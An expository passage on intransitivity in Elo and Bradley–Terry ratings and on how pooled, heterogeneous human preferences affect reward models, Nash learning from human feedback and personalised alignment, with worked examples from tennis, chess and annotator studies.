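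With 100 contestants, the cyclic part has 4,851 dimensions, and few data sets are large enough to estimate them all. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proposes measuring how cyclic a game is by comparing the sizes of the two parts. In its simulations of only three players, an accurate measurement took more than 1,000 games per pair, although a rough one took far fewer.

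### Ratings that depend on the schedule

Hamilton and colleagues also proved that if the table has any cyclic part, the final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. By final ratings they mean those at which no player's rating rises or falls on average. Write $q_{ij}$ for the share of games that are between $i$ and $j$, and $P_{ij}$ for $i$'s true chance of winning. The final ratings then satisfy

$$\sum_j q_{ij}\big[P_{ij} - \sigma(u_i - u_j)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

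This is the condition that expected wins equal actual wins. For a fixed schedule that connects all the players, it has exactly one solution once the rating scale has a set zero point. Fitting all the games at once by maximum likelihood gives the same ratings, so the problem isn't specific to Elo.

The proof uses schedules with only one path between any two players. On such a schedule the ratings can match every pairing exactly, and the rating gap between two players is the sum of the log-odds along the path. If the log-odds have a cyclic part, different paths between the same players can give different sums, so the rating gap can depend on the schedule.

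Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with odds of 3 to 1. If all pairs meet equally often, everyone wins half their games and gets the same score. But if the only games are A–B and B–C, A's score is 1.10 above B's and 2.20 above C's. A's lead over C is then 382 Elo points, which implies a 90% chance of beating C, while the true chance is 25%. Leaving out a different pairing would put B or C on top instead.

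Schedules between these extremes give ratings in between:

| A–C games for every ten A–B and ten B–C games | A's lead over C in Elo points | Forecast that A beats C | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 88 | 62% | 25% |
| 1 | 281 | 83% | 25% |
| 0 | 382 | 90% | 25% |

More games on the same schedule would only make these ratings more precise. The theorem also applies when there is no cycle. Take the league where A is a 75% favourite against both B and C, and B is a 75% favourite against C. A's forecast chance of beating C is 82% if all pairs meet equally often and 90% if A and C never meet.

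Many organisers choose pairs according to the players' current ratings, so the schedule changes with the results. Hamilton and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding that ratings may never settle when pairs are chosen this way. When all pairs meet equally often, as in a complete league, the ratings rank players by their share of wins. That order makes sense even in a game with many cycles, because it reflects how each player does against the whole field.

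### A rating made of two numbers

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give each player two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(a_i b_j - b_i a_j).$$

If every $b$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If every $b$ is positive, one can write $s = a/b$ and get

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(b_i b_j (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

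Here $s$ is the player's strength, which determines the favourite, and $b$ is the player's consistency. A consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's games are closer to coin tosses.

The second number, consistency, can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose A has a 55% chance of beating B and a 55% chance of beating C, while B has a 95% chance of beating C. A is the favourite against both opponents, but B wins more games in a balanced league, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21, reproduce all three chances and rank A first.

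If some values of $b$ are negative, the formula can also describe cycles. If each player is drawn as a point with coordinates $a$ and $b$, three points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1.13 around the origin reproduce the 3-to-1 cycle exactly. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, a game described by one pair of numbers per player has no cycles if the origin lies outside the smallest convex polygon containing the points, and has a cycle that includes every player if the origin lies inside it. More complicated games need several pairs of numbers per player.

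### How cyclic are real games?

Bertrand and colleagues fitted one pair of numbers per player to more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. They used only pairs of players who had met often. For chess players who had met more than 80 times, every $b$ was positive, so the fitted game had no cycles. StarCraft II looked less orderly, even among players who had met more than 200 times, but Bertrand and colleagues still concluded that both games are transitive.

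This shows that strength is the largest pattern in these games, but it doesn't show what percentage of the results is cyclic, so a smaller cyclic pattern could also exist. The StarCraft analysis also combined each player's games across the game's "races", which may have hidden cycles between races. Among games played by computer programs, the two-number rating improved forecasts most for those already known for cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops among several battlefields.

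Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, describe an earlier finding that many games resemble a spinning top, with most cycles among players of middling skill and the fewest among the best. They also found that the two-number method can fail, in one example splitting a game without cycles into two cyclic patterns.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) groups pairs of teams by how far their results depart from Bradley–Terry. Its model predicted unseen American League games better than Bradley–Terry did. In tennis, the neural network described earlier helped only when combined with a single rating.

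*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* has the broadest comparison. It tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results and rejected it on all of them, though changes in players' strength could also cause a rejection. It then compared how well three methods forecast each next result. One was Elo, one gave each player several numbers and so allowed cycles, and one simply used each pair's own record. These were some of the log losses:

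| Data | Average games per contestant | Elo | Several numbers | Pair's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo did better than the model that allows for cycles when players had few games, because that model has more numbers to estimate for each player and so needs more results. In the card game Hearthstone, the contestants were 27 types of deck, some designed to counter others. Elo's predictions there were slightly better than guessing 50% every time, and allowing for cycles more than doubled that improvement.

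The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to AI. Its data had far more votes per model than Hearthstone had games per deck, but allowing for cycles still didn't improve the forecasts. Any cycles between AI models must therefore be weak when votes are averaged over all visitors and prompts. Individual answers to a prompt could still form cycles.

### Do people's preferences between AI answers form cycles?

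Ordinary preference data can't show whether such cycles occur, because each response usually appears in only one comparison. Finding a cycle requires the same judges to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, and few studies have published such data.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) has one of the clearest designs, and it uses images instead of text. Ten professional designers took part, in two groups of five. For each prompt, every designer in a group saw images from four AI models and compared all six pairs. The study covered nine criteria, such as typography and colour, with 80 prompts for each.

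No designer's own choices contained a cycle. That is almost too consistent, since 3,600 sets of six choices should include a few slips. Designers continued until they had settled on a ranking, which may have encouraged them to keep their answers consistent. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people choose when they judge each pair separately.

Majority votes formed cycles on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. If five designers each ranked the images at random, the figure would be 21%. Zhu and colleagues applied the same analysis to three older data sets and found cycles in 6% of cases for AI images, 11% for sushi and 15% for films.

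Many of these cycles could be luck. Nearly half of the designers' majorities were 3 to 2, so one changed mind would reverse them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers roughly shared one order and departed from it at random. (Pooling votes can also create a cycle from people who are each perfectly consistent, which is a matter for the next section.)

AI judges are easier to test because they don't get tired. Their choices can also form cycles, and *ELSPR* (2025) suggests two causes. Some answers are so similar in quality that the judge can hardly tell them apart, and others are each best at something different, such as rigour or vividness. Only the second cause would produce the same cycle if the judge repeated its comparisons many times.

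Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) calls both pooled human judgements and AI judges' judgements "routinely intransitive". But Singh and Davidov note that psychologists have long debated how common real cycles are in people's choices. Nobody seems to have done a large-scale study that separates real cycles from chance ones in human judgements of written AI answers.

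### The general preference model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, adapted the two-number rating to reward modelling. Their general preference model reads a prompt and an answer and produces several pairs of numbers instead of one score. For two answers $i$ and $j$ to prompt $x$, the log-odds are

$$\sum_l \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\big),$$

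where $l$ runs over the pairs of numbers. The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ come from the prompt, so one kind of quality can matter more for a poem and another for a proof. With enough pairs of numbers, this formula can represent any table of log-odds.

A network that reads both answers together and predicts which one people prefer can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 runs, and the prediction can depend on which answer comes first. The general preference model needs only 100 runs, and if it gives A a 70% chance of beating B, it always gives B a 30% chance of beating A.

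Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on cycles they constructed from AI-generated ratings. They compared one pair of answers on honesty, for example, and the next on truthfulness. The model predicted all the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got 50% to 63% right. Any model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons right in a cycle of three. The test shows that the general preference model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

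The new model also raised accuracy on RewardBench, from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures use the best of four sizes of the new model for each network. But each RewardBench question is a choice between two answers, and a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get every question right. The improvement therefore probably has more to do with how well the networks learned than with cycles.

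Zhang and colleagues then used the rewards to train language models, and had GPT-4-turbo compare the models' answers with its own. After three rounds of training, the general preference model led to higher win rates than Bradley–Terry in all four settings. But it also led to longer answers, and the win rates adjusted for length were lower in all four, so it was not a clear improvement. In one setting, switching from Bradley–Terry to the general preference model raised the raw win rate from 38.6% to 41.5% but lowered the adjusted one from 40.4% to 39.0%, while the average answer grew from 1,969 tokens to 3,249.

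### Nash learning from human feedback

If preferences contain cycles, there may be no best answer for a language model to learn. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and others proposed, looks for a policy (a rule that gives the chance of each possible answer) that no other policy beats on average. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes its two stages. In the first, developers use maximum likelihood to fit a model of the chance $P(y \text{ beats } y')$ for any two answers. If that chance depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, this stage is ordinary reward modelling.

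The second stage treats training as a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \text{ beats } y').$$

The solution wins at least half the time against every other policy. If one answer beats all the others, the solution always gives that answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if every answer loses to some other answer, the solution has to choose between answers at random. In the 3-to-1 cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose 75% of the time to one that always gave C.

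The random choice can look strange in a less even cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time:

| Answer | Average win rate against the other two | How often the Nash policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 17% |
| B | 35% | 17% |
| C | 50% | 67% |

Bradley–Terry, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons, would rank A first. The Nash policy mostly gives C, and gives B as often as A although B usually loses. Each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so that no answer beats the policy more than half the time. That makes sense against an opponent in rock, paper, scissors, but someone asking for advice isn't trying to beat the answer they receive.

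Munos and others argued that the method gives more varied answers, which would help with creative writing. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* instead proposes that one policy answers first and another then tries to write an answer people would prefer. This suits cyclic preferences, because some other answer in the cycle always beats the first one.

### Is one score still good enough?

A single score seems good enough for most purposes, at least until someone shows that strong cycles are common in people's preferences between AI answers. In sport, models that allow cycles usually needed more results than were available, and preference data have even fewer comparisons per item. A reward model can apply what it learns from some answers to others, which helps, but it can also do this with extra patterns it might learn from noise.

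Many apparent cycles are probably mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that they cluster in the roughly one quarter of its data that covers subjective or contentious tasks. Its developers corrected conflicting labels or gave them less weight, then trained the single-score model that topped the 2025 results on RewardBench 2. Such cleaning may also remove real preferences. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which removes cycles from AI judges' verdicts, acknowledges this risk when answers are good in different ways.

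A developer who keeps a single score should still choose the comparisons carefully. The score measures how an answer does against the others in the training data, so if preferences are partly cyclic, a different mix of opponents would give different scores. If most of the data compare clear explanations with confusing ones, and few compare clear with thorough ones, the score for a thorough answer depends on indirect comparisons that may be wrong. Comparing each pair of these kinds directly, in similar numbers, would reduce the problem and provide the data needed to check for a cycle.

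## What if the judges disagree with one another?

At the end of 2018, Rafael Nadal was the best player in the world on clay but not indoors. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) estimates a separate rating for each surface, with Nadal at 2,061 on clay, almost 150 points ahead of Novak Djokovic, and at 1,932 on indoor hard courts, one point behind Roger Federer. A single rating blends these numbers according to how many matches are played on each surface. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) counted 144 matches among these three players, 84 of them on hard courts, 48 on clay and 12 on grass, so Elo favours players who are strong on hard courts.

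Suppose A beats B 80% of the time on clay and 40% of the time on hard courts. If they play equally often on each, A wins 60% of their matches, and a forecast of 60% is wrong by 20 percentage points on both surfaces. Data from more matches would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the error on either surface.

Tennis records include the surface, so a forecaster can add it to the model, but preference data often don't include any information about the judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the model's input. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's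 votes learns to give that information a lower score, although a few students badly need it.

### Votes don't show how much people care

Suppose 60% of judges slightly prefer answer X, valuing it at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer Y, valuing it at 5 and X at 0. The average value is then 0.6 for X and 2.0 for Y, assuming that different people's utilities can be compared on a common scale, which is debatable. If all the judges vote for the answer they prefer, X gets 60% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry model puts X's score 0.41 above Y's.

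The same lead of 0.41 would appear if all the judges slightly preferred X but each picked it only 60% of the time. If they always picked it, the lead would be infinite, even though their preference was still slight. A fitted score therefore mixes how good an answer is with how much people agree about it.

Inconsistent judges can improve the result here. If each judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with these utilities as scores, the first group picks X only 73% of the time, while the second picks Y more than 99% of the time. Y then wins 56% of the votes, because the majority's preference for X is weak enough that its judges sometimes pick Y. X wins only if the first group picks it more than about 83% of the time.

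### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to pooled votes ranks the answers by their Borda count. The Borda count comes from an old voting rule and, for paired comparisons, is each option's average share of the votes against the others. The proof is close to Zermelo's proof that win totals give the Bradley–Terry order in a complete league.

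For example, suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| Answer | Votes against X | Votes against Y | Votes against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X beats each of the others by majority vote, but Y has the highest Borda count. The fitted scores give Y a 58% chance of beating X, though only 40% of the judges prefer Y to X. Without Z in the data, X would come first.

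The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a score for each answer that can take any value. A real reward model meets none of these conditions exactly. Equal numbers of comparisons matter most, because changing the mix of pairs can change the ranking even with unlimited data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, using 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then calculated the rankings that pooled comparisons would give. Sampling some options more often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136.

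Pooling can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, one third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and the medium one is worth 1, but the medium one wins the vote, with only 50.3% against each of the others.

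The Borda count gives judges a reason to vote dishonestly. In the table above, the majority could pretend to prefer Z to Y. Y's average would fall from 70% to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, so X would come first with 60%. A company's paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but users who care about the chatbot's answers might.

The ranking does match average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each. Random slips might satisfy this, but a minority that needs one particular kind of answer doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other method can solve the problem in general from anonymous votes. If the 60% had cared a lot about X and the 40% only slightly about Y, consistent judges would have cast the same votes.

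### Consistent people, circular majorities

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate how common cycles are. With three answers, if every division of the population among the six possible rankings is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is about 6%. They also prove that for any fixed panel of at least three judges, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that the judges' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce formula with strengths in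 a limited range.

The second result is less serious than it sounds. For any two answers that formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so the whole population has no cycles. Cycles appear in small panels because each panel is a random sample, and with enough answers some of its majorities will form a cycle by chance. A cycle among poor answers also does no harm if one answer beats all the others. The paper shows that such an overall winner becomes rare too, but with three judges its probability falls slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

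### How often do annotators agree?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two annotators who compared the same summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 73% agreement among the annotators who produced its training data and 77% among a separate group. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80%, even though its annotators could also declare a tie.

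People disagree more on other tasks. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose from four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% by chance. That works out to 57% agreement between any two annotators. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges agreed on about a quarter of the items.

The rate at which two judges agree doesn't show whether they disagree because of taste or because of mistakes. Two judges will agree about 73% of the time if each independently picks the better answer with probability 84%. They will agree equally often if 84% of people always prefer one answer and 16% always prefer the other. If asked again, judges would repeat their first choice about 73% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

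In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them, and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, and the task was unusual because the answers differed in how they used personal information. If people are commonly this inconsistent, much of the disagreement between annotators could be noise. The researchers in the summarisation study also agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons with each other, so they may have missed things when working alone.

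But some of the disagreement is clearly about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons that had split annotators and found disputes that more careful annotators would not settle, over an answer's length, its layout, and whether the model should have refused.

### How bad can pooling be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by "distortion". This is the highest average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that a method learns, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with a number $\beta$ for how consistently choices follow utilities:

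$$P(\text{a person picks } X \text{ over } Y) = \sigma\big(\beta(u_X - u_Y)\big).$$

If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited votes. For the Borda count, and so for a reward model optimised without any limit, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number:

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
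|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 6.4 |

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 9.2% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. Votes between any two answers then split 50–50. A is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other answer, but it can't be identified from the votes.

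Nash learning, which aims to find a policy that no other policy beats, achieves the best possible guarantee, whereas the distortion of ordinary reward modelling can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when training must also keep the language model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena's ranking also pools the votes of people with different needs, so its top model may not be the most useful on average. These are all worst cases that the authors constructed, so they don't measure how much users lose in practice.

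### Recording who the judges are

If developers know which group a judge belongs to, they can learn what each group prefers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for doing this when groups may overlap, as students and people over 40 do. The method learns one policy whose answers depend on the user's groups, and it matches the best possible distortion guarantee within every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the policy is free to choose it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

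In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with each person's ratings turned into a single simulated vote, the method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on pooled votes. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and the method needs a large total number of votes if some groups are small. It also has no worst-case advantage if the groups are unrelated to what people want. For example, splitting the Pell Grant votes by age might not help much, but splitting them by income would.

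Knowing which votes came from the same person helps, even if nothing else is known about the judges. If people who choose the longer answer to one prompt also tend to choose the longer answer to another, their choices reflect taste and not just carelessness. Shirali and colleagues use these linked votes to estimate how much tastes vary, then apply an approximate correction to direct preference optimization.

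With a vote from every group on every pair, one can recover the average utility exactly. Suppose two equally large groups follow the Bradley–Terry model, and X's score minus Y's is 1 for the first group and −5 for the second. Looking only at cases where one voter from each group chose the same answer,

$$\frac{P(\text{both pick } X)}{P(\text{both pick } Y)} = e^{1} \times e^{-5} = e^{-4}.$$

The logarithm, −4, is the sum of the two differences, so the average difference is −2. But the two voters disagree 73% of the time, and the method discards all those votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every method in a broad class that trains the language model directly on the votes has to discard such votes. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging their scores uses every vote, but takes more computation.

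Developers can also try to detect hidden context without recording it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. They used Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left out the labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking answers by the low end of their distributions reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the average of the same distributions gave 32%, so the benefit came from ranking disputed answers lower.

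### Finding groups that nobody recorded

A mixture model assumes that the judges belong to a few unknown groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. With two groups, the first making up a share $w$ of the judges,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = w\,\sigma(u_i - u_j) + (1 - w)\,\sigma(v_i - v_j),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two groups' scores. Fitting the model means finding both sets of scores and $w$ from the pooled votes.

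The scores of two groups of judges cannot be determined from win rates if there are more unknowns than pairs. With four items, there are seven unknowns (three score differences per group and one group's share) but only six pairs. With five items, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that five items are enough if the data include every pair, except in cases that have probability zero when scores are drawn at random.

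One exception is when two equally large groups have exactly opposite tastes, because every pair then splits 50–50, however strong those tastes are. Groups close to this case can be recovered in theory, but only with an enormous number of votes. The theorem also covers only two groups and needs the exact win rate of every pair, whereas most preference data have one vote on one pair of answers per prompt. A neural network can combine evidence from many prompts, but the result then depends on how well the network generalises.

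Several votes from each person make the groups easier to find. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that comparisons of two answers are not enough in general and that developers need preferences among three.

### A separate score for every user?

Personalised reward models go further and predict what each user prefers. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that infers a hidden variable for each user and uses it to compute scores. Ordinary reward models do poorly at this task, and making them larger doesn't reliably help. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters was right 66% to 75% of the time, depending on the subject, and a version with 20 billion did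 worse on all three subjects.

Each user provides little data. Tennis has the same problem with grass, where the season is short. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Match Results*, give each player an overall strength plus an adjustment for each surface, and pull the adjustments towards zero when there are few matches. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026) instead uses a correlation between surfaces, where a value of 1 gives one common strength and 0 gives separate ratings.

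The same compromise would work for judges. Suppose users' personal adjustments to the gap between long and short answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. After ten fairly even comparisons, the best estimate of one user's adjustment is 38% of the estimate from that user's votes alone, and after 100 comparisons it is 86%. A new user therefore gets nearly the same scores as everyone else. Fang and colleagues note that much of the statistical theory for judge-specific effects is still missing.

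So pooling is often better when votes are scarce or noisy. In the summarisation study, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) cites evidence that models without personalisation often outperform personalised ones, and trains its model to use a person's profile only when that improves the answer.

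Pooling judgments can also make sense even with plenty of data. Shirali and colleagues suggest that one policy for everyone may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people feel, which can be useful because it limits the influence of a few people with extreme views. In the Pell Grant example, however, this same property hides what the poorer students need, so a developer should record income or ask those students separately.
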